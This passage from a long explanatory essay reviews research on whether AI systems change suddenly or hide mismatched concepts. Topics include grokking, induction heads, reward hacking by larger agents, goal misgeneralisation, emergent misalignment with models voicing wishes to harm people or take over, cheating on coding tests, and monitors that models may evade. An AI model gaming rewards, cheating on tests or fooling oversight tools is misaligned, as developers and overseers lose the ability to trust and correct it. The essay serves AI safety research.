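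The server agent shows another limit. As long as approvals and log entries always occur together, either both are natural latents or neither is, so the mathematics doesn't determine which one the agent is using.

If the agent learns to write to the log, an entry no longer shows whether the operator approved, and a pair of observations that includes the log no longer satisfies redundancy. A latent is therefore natural only for a particular range of situations. A more capable agent may also predict the operator better than people can, which would violate the assumption that both models make the same predictions.

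### Applying the theory to large models

Developers usually train a large model to behave safely after it has learned a great deal from text. Saxe and colleagues warn that their solution doesn't apply to a network that already contains substantial knowledge. If it did, a distinction with $s = 2$ that started at $a_0 = 0.1$ would reach 10% of full strength after only $0.19\tau$, so the long wait would almost disappear. But the existing knowledge might be spread unevenly between layers or mix several distinctions together, and learning could then look very different.

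Nobody knows the equivalent of $s$ for a large model's concept of consent, or whether it has a single value, and nobody has found the concept's equivalent of a previous-token head. Howe adds that a company usually trains a frontier model only once, and has no matching models that can't acquire the ability in question. The company therefore has no good way to estimate how often a warning signal would be wrong, although Howe thinks it could in principle build matching models by removing the relevant data.

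A natural latent would help only partly. It would guarantee that the AI's world model contained the information needed for a translation, but people would still have to find that information, and the AI might not use it when deciding what to do.

The theory allows small training steps to produce a concept after a long period with almost no visible change. It doesn't show that large models acquire alignment-relevant concepts this way, and it sets no minimum on how much warning people would get if they did.

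## Training experiments on sudden and hidden change

The networks that Saxe and colleagues solved are far simpler than a language model. Researchers test whether other networks also change suddenly by comparing many checkpoints from one training run, or by training a series of agents that differ in capability.

### Changes inside language models

Howe could forecast induction because researchers already knew much about how it forms. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues had followed 34 language models through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In models with more than one layer, the difference was under 0.15 nats (the natural unit of loss) until the model had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was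 about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, compared with less than 1.2 times before the change.

Induction heads formed in the same window, so the change was abrupt both inside the network and in its behaviour. The change made some predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted that "Dursley" would follow "Mrs" again.

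Olsson and colleagues also tested whether the heads cause the improvement. A one-layer model normally can't form them, and it never learns much from context. When the team altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models learned to use context and deeper models learned to do so earlier. Removing the heads from small models that lacked the usual extra processing layers eliminated almost all their in-context learning. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and the team had about 15 checkpoints for each. Fifteen evenly spaced checkpoints would be almost 7% of training apart, so a change that took 1% of training would usually fall between two of them.

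*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that a small model can change how it does a task during training. Early on, attention heads in the first layer contribute directly to the output. By the end, cutting their direct connection to the output lowers accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, because the answer now comes from the induction heads in the second layer.

In grokking, a network's internals start changing long before its behaviour does. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

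The team then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns the numbers $a$ and $b$ into angles and gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),$$

where $k$ takes the five values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight on each. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency would not separate the answers well, since with $k=14$ an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. With equal weights on all five, that answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

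Nanda and colleagues checked how much each earlier checkpoint relied on the five frequencies by removing them from the network's output and measuring the loss on the training pairs. Removing them should do little harm to memorised answers but ruin answers that the network calculates. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 this loss rose steadily, while the ordinary training loss and test loss stayed flat. Over those 8,000 epochs, the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with a general method. The sudden improvement came only afterwards, as training removed the remaining memorised answers.

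Someone who tested the network only on the training pairs would never have noticed the change. It was an improvement, but the same tests could also have missed a harmful change. The effect depends on the set-up. Without a penalty on large weights or something similar, the network never grokked, and with enough training data, the long gap between fitting the training pairs and generalizing disappeared.

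*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) finds two jumps in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. In the first, which is internal, the model's attention abruptly starts to link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. This pattern then levels off while the loss keeps falling, and in the second jump the model abruptly gets better at grammar tasks, such as preferring "These patients do respect themselves" to the same sentence with "himself". Both jumps remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, so the scoring did not create them.

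The researchers also altered training to change when the attention pattern appeared, and grammatical ability always came after it. The pattern's arrival was therefore a useful signal that grammar would soon improve. But across 25 models with different random starting points, those with a stronger pattern were no better at grammar.

### Knowing what to measure

People found the early changes in grokking and grammar because they knew what to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. In the addition network, nobody could have tracked the five frequencies before knowing which five the network would use. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the sudden change will happen. Howe avoided this problem by studying some training runs and using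 them to forecast others, which works only if the next model forms the ability in the same way.

Researchers can sometimes base the measure on human knowledge instead. As Nanda and colleagues mention, McGrath and others found that AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and reinvented human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. A chess concept such as having more pieces than the opponent is easy to calculate from the board, so researchers can look for it at every checkpoint, but nobody can calculate a concept like consent from a description of a situation.

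Researchers can also look for any rapid change in what a model writes, without choosing a measure first. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) tries this on the Pythia, Mistral and Llama 3 models, varying the stage of training, the randomness of the output, or a number in the prompt. The method could find changes that nobody had thought to look for, but only once they affect the model's output on the chosen prompts. It would have missed the 8,000 epochs of hidden progress in the addition network if the prompts had all been training pairs.

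### More capable agents and a flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) came closest to testing the sharp left turn argument itself in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to do whatever earns it reward. The agents received a *proxy* reward that only approximated what the designers wanted. The researchers also measured the *true* reward, which the agents never received. They then made the agents more capable, mostly by making their networks 100 to 10,000 times as large.

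They built four environments.

- *Traffic.* The agent controls a few self-driving cars among human-driven ones, where a ramp joins a highway or the lanes narrow. The aim is short journeys with little acceleration.
- *COVID response.* The agent raises, lowers or keeps restrictions in a simulated population based on data from Austin, Texas.
- *Blood glucose.* Every five minutes, the agent decides how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.
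- *Riverraid.* The agent flies a plane in an Atari game.

They tried nine proxies. With five of them, larger agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt. Nanda and colleagues cite this experiment in their introduction as showing that making a network as little as 30% larger can lead to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the reward.

Pan and colleagues call a proxy "ontological" if it captures the same concept with a different quantity. For example, designers who want to reduce congestion could reward high average speed instead of short journeys. These proxies most closely resemble mismatched concepts. With three of the four ontological proxies, larger agents led to worse results, and in two of those cases the decline was abrupt.

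The clearest case came from the average-speed proxy. Smaller agents merged their cars onto the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic already there. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars each travel 2 kilometres at 20 metres per second, taking 100 seconds. If one car stays on the ramp, the other 19 can travel at 22 metres per second. The average speed rises to 20.9 metres per second, but if the stopped car takes 600 seconds, the average journey time, which the designers wanted to keep low, rises to about 116 seconds.

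The agents all had the same reward, but only the larger ones found this way of exploiting it. This is a small example of the fixed-mismatch version of the argument, in which the flaw stays the same but matters more as ability grows. Someone who extrapolated from the smaller agents might have expected the larger ones to merge more skilfully. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends would not catch every case.

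Greater ability didn't always lower the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, while the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving and shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more, although some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

Two of the five bad results also depend on what the researchers counted as the true aim. In the COVID environment, larger agents imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They did badly because the true reward, unlike the proxy, included the political damage from restricting people before there were clear signs of infection. In the glucose environment, larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. An emergency visit costs \$1,350 and a unit of insulin costs \$0.32,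 so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger agents' treatment still cost more overall, which is a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest plan, though a patient with good insurance might prefer it.

Checking whether the proxy usually agrees with the true reward would not have reliably predicted exploitation of the proxy. Pan and colleagues compared the two rewards over 30 episodes for each of several agents and generally found a strong positive correlation, even in some cases where larger agents went on to exploit the proxy. The average-speed proxy, their most striking case, was the exception. Its correlation with the true reward was negative, so the check would have given a warning. But the check requires a measurement of the true reward, and designers often use a proxy because they don't have that measurement.

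### Detecting the bad agents

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a detector could pick out the bad agents. They gave it a small or medium-sized *trusted* agent that people had found acceptable. The detector measured how differently each new agent would act in the same situations, using either the Jensen–Shannon or the Hellinger distance between probability distributions. The percentages below are the chance that a detector gives a random bad agent a higher suspicion score than a random acceptable one, so guessing would get 50%.

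| Task | Agents (bad) | Average Jensen–Shannon distance | Average Hellinger distance | Range of Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, average speed | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
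| COVID, no political cost | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The two that use average distance were little better than guessing on the average-speed proxy, while the third did well on the COVID task and badly on another. Someone choosing a detector would therefore need some idea of which flaw to expect. The figures are also imprecise. The first task has only $7 \times 3 = 21$ pairs of a bad agent and an acceptable one, so ranking one more pair correctly would raise the score by almost five percentage points.

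The detectors probably did poorly in part because a new agent can differ from the trusted one by being better. They also examine agents only after training, so they could prevent a bad agent's release but would not warn that the next, larger agent will be bad.

The experiment has a more important limitation as a test of the sharp left turn, which is that the agents' designers specified the wrong aim. The flawed reward function rewarded the bad behaviour during training, and the larger agents learned to do what it rewarded. In the server example, by contrast, the agent learned the wrong concept even though every training case was consistent with the right one.

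### A mismatch that training could not show

The coin game resembles the server example more closely. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, which was exactly what the designers wanted it to do, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports training an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. More levels of the same kind could not have shown whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

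The researchers move only the coin, so the network and its abilities don't change suddenly. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ordinary tests can miss a mismatch, but not the claim that a jump in ability will expose it.

It also shows that slightly more varied training can remedy the mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that agents made it less often if the coin sometimes appeared in random places during training. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. Training on a modest variety of forged log entries might likewise help the server agent learn what approval means, although the log is only one of the things that could mislead it.

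*CoinRun* also tested an agent that used an algorithm for concept extrapolation, the approach Armstrong recommends. The agent kept learning in the new levels without any reward information, and the paper reports that it generalised to the right goal. This is encouraging, but the agent had to practise in the new levels first, and an agent that can do damage as soon as it enters a new situation might not get that chance.

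### Narrow training with broad effects

The experiments so far each involve one kind of task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a case where narrow training changed a model's behaviour much more widely. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) on code with security flaws. Its answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers. This was the first example of emergent misalignment.

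The effect is real but less common than the early results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original team chose its eight main questions because they had produced interesting answers. The misalignment rate was 20% on those eight and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model wrote that the speaker would end the friendship when it had been fine-tuned on secure code, but described a murder when it had been fine-tuned on insecure code. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

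GPT-4o showed the effect again, with misalignment 13.4 percentage points higher on this benchmark and deception 23.1 points higher on another. But only two of twelve open models showed it in both runs with different random seeds. Both models had more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect was generally stronger in larger models. Experiments on small models might therefore miss a danger that appears with scale, which could matter a great deal for a sharp left turn. However, the estimate of this trend with size comes from only 13 models, and the researchers had to guess the size of GPT-4o because it is unpublished.

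Schreiber and Goldstein also tracked when the misalignment appeared. They trained each model for about 40 steps and saved about eight checkpoints. At the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment stayed near zero until step 8 and then rose sharply. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, developers could have stopped training early, kept at least 90% of the task performance and avoided measurable misalignment. In the other two, they would have had to stop when the model had learned 75% or 87% of the task.

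Misalignment appeared rather suddenly in behaviour, but eight checkpoints are too few to tell exactly how suddenly. A "safe" checkpoint is one where the difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant, so a small change might have begun earlier. The task score gives no sign of the problem, so to find where to stop training in a new case, developers would have to test the model on matters unrelated to code.

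Schreiber and Goldstein describe another study, by Arnold and Lörch, that helps explain the late onset. Changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in the model's behaviour, and alignment got worse after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A developer watching the overall change would mostly have seen changes in the model's style.

### An abrupt turn in the weights

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for an abrupt change inside the model. They left its original weights $W$ alone and trained only a very small addition,

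$$\Delta W = \alpha\, b a^\top,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Researchers can then follow everything the model learns in fine-tuning by watching two vectors. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the model learned the directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and the transition was also visible in how misalignment scaled.

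One way to see the transition is to measure how sharply a vector $v$ turns. If $v_t$ is its value at step $t$, the measure is

$$\cos\theta_t = \frac{(v_{t+5}-v_t)\cdot(v_{t-5}-v_t)}{\lVert v_{t+5}-v_t\rVert\;\lVert v_{t-5}-v_t\rVert}.$$

This equals −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and +1 if it goes back the way it came.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model and a dataset of risky financial advice. The model became misaligned, and the measure spiked at about step 200, but the spike did not coincide with the change in behaviour. When the team trained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again, the spike did not return, and the vectors kept turning back and forth whether the model was becoming better or worse. This counts against using the spike as an early-warning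 signal. However, the spike came from the two-vector version and the misalignment scores came from a version with a much larger addition, which weakens the comparison.

Rao and colleagues also corrected a misleading early result. About 40 examples of good advice had seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and more bad advice no longer brought it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. A developer who trusted the first result would have overestimated the model's safety.

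Rao and colleagues used a judge model to score each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates of misalignment shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that these rates don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

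A continuous measure avoids the threshold. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The models gave misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of unrelated prompts. The researchers also used fixed pairs of good and bad answers to measure how much fine-tuning raised the likelihood of the bad answer relative to the good one. This relative likelihood rose in nine of ten held-out pairs for all three models. Developers could track it at every checkpoint, much as Perez and Nanda proposed. However, the medical model wrote the bad answers, so the pairs may suit that model best.

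### When models learn to cheat

Betley's team trained its model directly on examples of bad behaviour, which a careful company would try to avoid. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*. They trained a model in coding environments that Anthropic had used in production, and also trained it on synthetic documents. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises the resulting model as strongly and consistently misaligned.

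The same article describes a different outcome when the researchers used reinforcement learning alone. Their model learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned. It mostly cheated where cheating was a fairly easy way to succeed.

Both models had learned to cheat, but only one generalised this to other kinds of bad behaviour. A model that cheats on coding tests could be learning to seek reward whenever it is easy, or to act as the kind of AI that breaks rules. Both would lead to the same behaviour on the coding tests, just as seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level did in the coin levels. The synthetic documents may explain the difference in results, but the two experiments probably differed in other ways too. An experiment that varied only the documents would make it easier to tell.

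### Whether the concept changed

These results could mean that a model's concept of harm has changed, or that the model has kept the concept and begun to use it differently, much as an actor who plays a villain still knows what cruelty is. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises evidence that fine-tuning on different kinds of bad behaviour leads towards a shared internal representation of general misalignment. This general solution is more stable than one limited to the training task, gives a lower loss and has more influence on the model's predictions on pretraining text. OpenAI researchers had earlier found a "toxic persona" feature whose activation controls emergent misalignment, and Vetter and colleagues later traced features associated with the misaligned persona to pretraining documents. If these accounts are right, the model had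 already learned what a malicious character is like before fine-tuning made it act like one.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found more direct evidence that the effects of fine-tuning depend on the existing model. They recorded the model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from them how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This would be surprising if fine-tuning built a new concept from nothing. They also varied how the model learned, looking for a solution that fitted the training data equally well without the broad misalignment, but did not find a strong one.

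Rao and colleagues gave their misaligned model a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment, because it still handled them largely as before. The misalignment appeared mainly when people asked it harmless questions. The model therefore seems to have kept whatever concept of harm it used to recognise dangerous requests, even though that concept no longer prevented harmful advice elsewhere.

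None of this rules out some change in the concept itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports evidence that different fine-tuned models can be misaligned in qualitatively different ways, so one shared representation probably doesn't explain all of them. A better test would be to have a model sort several hundred cases as harmful or harmless before and after fine-tuning, and compare both its answers and the internal features behind them. If the sorting stayed the same while the model's behaviour got worse, the failure would be in how the concept guides behaviour.

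A failure of this kind in the server agent would fit neither version of the argument. The agent's concept of approval could stay intact and match the operator's in every situation, yet narrow training on a different task could stop the agent from acting on it. Asking the agent about approval would then not reveal the problem. The operator could still detect it by watching what the agent does, or by monitoring the internal features that appear when the agent starts to disregard permission.

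Monitoring known features has limits too. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes to selected internal features during fine-tuning, which prevents much of the misalignment in ordinary training runs. With longer training, misalignment returned despite the penalty. The model may have learned the same behaviour in another way, or the penalty may have been too weak. In either case, a company that monitored only the penalised features could miss the problem.

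### From small experiments to a broad jump

Experiments with small or deliberately flawed training setups can show that sudden and hidden changes are possible. A network can replace one way of solving a task with another while its answers on the training examples stay the same, and more capable agents can suddenly exploit a reward that weaker agents followed as intended. These experiments are much weaker evidence of how often such changes happen by accident in a large model, because the researchers chose cases where they expected to find them.

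Each experiment also lacks something the sharp left turn requires. In grokking, a model suddenly gains one narrow skill, and the experiments don't test goals. Pan and colleagues link greater ability to worse behaviour, but only within one simulated task at a time. They also trained agents of different sizes separately, so the results don't show one agent changing its behaviour as it learns.

Emergent misalignment changes a model's behaviour across many subjects at once, while its abilities stay roughly the same or decline. Alignment can therefore fail broadly without the jump in ability that the sharp left turn argument describes. In one respect this is more worrying than the original argument, since a company could cause such a failure in a routine update. But it also makes the problem easier to study, because the model doesn't get better at hiding the failure or resisting correction.

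The researchers in these experiments usually knew where the flaw was because they had put it there. They knew the true reward, or that the coin had moved, so they could choose measurements that would reveal the problem. A company that doesn't know about its model's mismatch can't choose measurements this way, so an experiment in which the researchers catch every failure may make detection look easier than it is.

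A closer test would use a series of agents, each more capable than the last in many areas, trained in a sandbox where approvals and log entries always match. One team would introduce several hidden mismatches of this kind. A second team, not told what the mismatches were, would try to find them before the agents could write to the log. The researchers could then vary the gap in ability between successive agents and see whether the second team missed more mismatches when the gap was larger.

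## Measurements of AI concepts against human ones as models improve

Researchers can directly measure how much some concepts in ordinary models differ from human ones, and see whether the difference shrinks as models improve. Planting mismatches in a model can show how good people are at finding them, but it doesn't measure this difference. The continuity reply would be much stronger if the difference shrank steadily.

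### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, uses a curve to predict how understandable models are at different levels of ability. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes this curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Hubinger wrote the post after much discussion with Olah, but he warns that it is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

People can easily understand a very simple model, such as a linear regression, but models become harder to understand as they get more complicated. Olah's explanation is that these models are still too small to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only partly match those concepts. Stronger models can express the full concepts, which makes them easier to understand again. For example, Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He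 expected this improvement to continue until about human level, after which he thought models would use concepts that were still crisp but "quite alien".

If this is right, people will understand AI concepts best when AI is around human level, and gradually less well after that. Hubinger thinks interpretability would still be useful up to AGI, though perhaps not far past it. He also suspects that the final decline only reflects the limits of unaided people, and that overseers with AI assistance might still be able to understand the concepts.

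The curve is based on the assumption that concepts lie along a single line, with human ones between confused and alien ones. But a system could go straight from confused concepts to alien ones. Current systems are also far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so "human level" isn't a single point. A system's concepts in chess could already be alien while its concept of consent was still confused.

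### How to compare two sets of concepts

The simplest way to compare concepts is to ask for *similarity judgements*. Researchers show somebody three items and ask which is the odd one out. Given "borrowing", "stealing" and "fraud", most people would probably choose "borrowing". From thousands of answers, researchers can draw a map on which similar items lie close together. They can then ask a model the same questions, draw a map from its answers, and compare the two maps without looking inside the model.

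Another way is to compare activations. Researchers give two models the same $n$ items and find the $k$ items that each model places nearest to each one. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of nearest neighbours of item $i$ in model A, the *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose $k$ is 2. If model A places "fraud" and "burglary" nearest to "stealing", and model B places "fraud" and "borrowing" nearest, they share one of two neighbours and score 0.5 on that item. A score of 1 means the models agree on every neighbour of every item, and unrelated models score about $k/(n-1)$ on average. The method needs no translation between the models because it compares only which items each model places near each other.

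### Whether models converge on each other

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argued that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that could do more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures, even though most of these vision models had never trained on text.

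Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks might converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so broader training leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend to find simple solutions, which further reduces the options.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. With enough data and capacity, the similarity it assigns to observations $a$ and $b$ becomes

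$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together and $c$ is a constant. If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of short periods, and occur together in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance. The logarithm is about 3.9. Now suppose that words and pictures are just two sets of labels for the same events. Relabelling events doesn't change how often they occur together, so a network trained on words and a network trained on pictures will learn the same similarities.

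This proof requires every observation to correspond to exactly one event. Huh and colleagues accept that models can't fully converge if their data contain different information, and give the example that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a picture. The same problem arises between people and language models. A person learns about consent partly by giving it, refusing it and seeing how others react, while a language model learns about it from text.

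The hypothesis, like Wentworth's work on natural latents, concerns how systems represent the world. Soares could accept it completely, because he already expects capable systems to agree about the facts and differ in their goals.

The measured agreement between vision and language models was also low. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

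### The dispute over convergence

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. On many measures, two unrelated models look more alike if their layers represent each input with more numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

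To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and recalculated the score many times. If $\tau$ is a score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a small model might score 0.40 where $\tau$ is 0.30, and a large one 0.50 where $\tau$ is 0.42. Both corrected scores are about 0.14, even though the large model's raw score is higher.

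The correction greatly affected measures of the overall arrangement of items. For one common measure, the correlation between similarity to vision models and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart the items are.

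*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questioned even the agreement about neighbours. The original test used only 1,024 pictures and captions, so an item's ten nearest neighbours might not be very similar to it. Two models could agree on them because the set contained nothing closer. With 15 million items, both models find much better matches, but often different ones. For a picture of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. The score for a typical pair of this kind fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, fell much less under the same conditions.

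The agreement was stable when the neighbourhood was always 1% of the items, however many there were. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to a point, so the difference isn't just due to missing information.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the original trend had continued. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' similarity to a vision model levelled off instead of rising as predicted. The trend partly continued when they used older tests that are closer to predicting text.

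Researchers do not yet agree on whether models converge in how they arrange items overall. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures Gröger and colleagues compared differ in more than scale, since some use neighbours and others use distances. Its preferred global measure links all the items into the shortest possible network without loops, and by that measure models converge. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the links two models shared were between nearest neighbours, so the global measure mostly repeated the local one.

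Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the correction by Gröger and colleagues. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from each model's own features, without comparing the models, which suggests that much of it came from the correction. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best-matching ones, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They also attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found to using a fixed number of neighbours, which covers shorter distances in a larger collection.

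Much of this dispute is about how strict a test of convergence should be, and Shi and colleagues are probably right that one pair of models can pass a loose test and fail a strict one. Strict tests matter more for finding hidden mismatches. An agent that relies on the approval log and one that relies on the operator's actual decisions would both place "approved change" close to "logged approval" and far from "sabotage". They would agree on these broad categories, and the dangerous difference between them would be in finer distinctions.

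Language models agree with each other in detail. Koepke and colleagues gave six of them captions of pictures from the same category, such as one breed of dog, and correlated the similarities each model assigned. The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, even across different families of models. This agreement is useful for applying what people learn about one model's concepts to the next. But it also means that one language model may be a poor check on another, because both could make the same mistake.

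*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to settle what a representation is about, and raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. Something in a frog's brain that responds to both flies and small black pellets could represent flies, with some errors, or it could correctly represent "fly or pellet". Similarly, two server agents might both have a feature that responds to real approvals and convincing forgeries. Even if the features matched perfectly, the match wouldn't show whether either agent was making a mistake.

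### Comparisons with people and brains

Models could converge on each other while moving away from people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) therefore adds the assumption that brains share the representation that models are approaching. If they do, larger and more broadly trained models should match brain activity better.

Some results fit this prediction. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* reports that language models asked to infer concepts form representations that predict human judgements and closely match patterns of brain activity. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared 4,442 word concepts in people with those in OpenAI's older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models matched people closely on dimensions such as emotion, but less closely on the senses and movement. GPT-4 matched people more closely than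 GPT-3.5 did, and its gains were associated with its additional training on images.

The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 fits the rising part of Olah's curve, but two models are too few to show a trend. The remaining weakness could matter for the concept of harm, because people's idea of harm draws partly on bodily experiences such as pain. However, a model might correctly predict that people avoid burns even if it represents heat differently than they do.

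The best evidence of divergence comes from vision. Earlier studies found that networks better at recognising objects were also better at predicting how neurons in a monkey's brain respond to pictures. The correlation across those networks was 0.92, although it was weaker among the best ones. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found that this relationship had reversed among newer networks.

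Researchers tested 135 networks against recordings of neurons in two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects. For each network, they fitted a simple mapping from its activations to the neurons' responses, then tested the mapping on held-out pictures. As networks became more accurate at recognising objects, their predictions of the neurons' responses got worse. A network with 84.9% accuracy at recognising objects predicted the responses no better than one with 74.3% accuracy. Neither training on more data nor using newer architectures solved the problem.

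This rise and fall looks much like Olah's curve, but the explanation may be different. Olah expected models to stop using human concepts after finding better ones. Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate networks relied heavily on the background of a picture, while the monkeys' neurons responded more to faces, objects and the things that usually appear with faces. The background is often a good clue to what a picture shows, but this shortcut will fail when an object appears somewhere unusual. These networks seem more like the coin agent, which learned to run to the end of the level, than like a model with better concepts.

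The recordings are also limited to 95 neurons and 28 pictures, and the researchers who made them had chosen brain areas that respond to faces. But Linsley and colleagues found the same trend in three other sets of recordings. The networks all date from 2023 or earlier, but Linsley and others drew the same general conclusion in the title of a later article, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025).

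Linsley and colleagues partly reversed the decline. In an online game, people had marked which parts of about 200,000 pictures mattered for recognising the object. The team trained six networks to recognise objects and to rely on the same parts of each picture as people did. These networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the ordinary ones. The training method doesn't have to reduce accuracy, so developers may not have to choose between ability and more human concepts.

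A similar method might work for consent. People could mark the facts that make a case consensual, such as what a patient knew and whether she was free to refuse, and developers could train a model to rely on those facts. But Hubinger quotes a warning by Olah and others that a model trained to look correct under an interpretability tool might learn to fool the tool. The result would also depend on whether the marked cases included unusual ones, such as those with forged log entries.

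### When concepts appear in training

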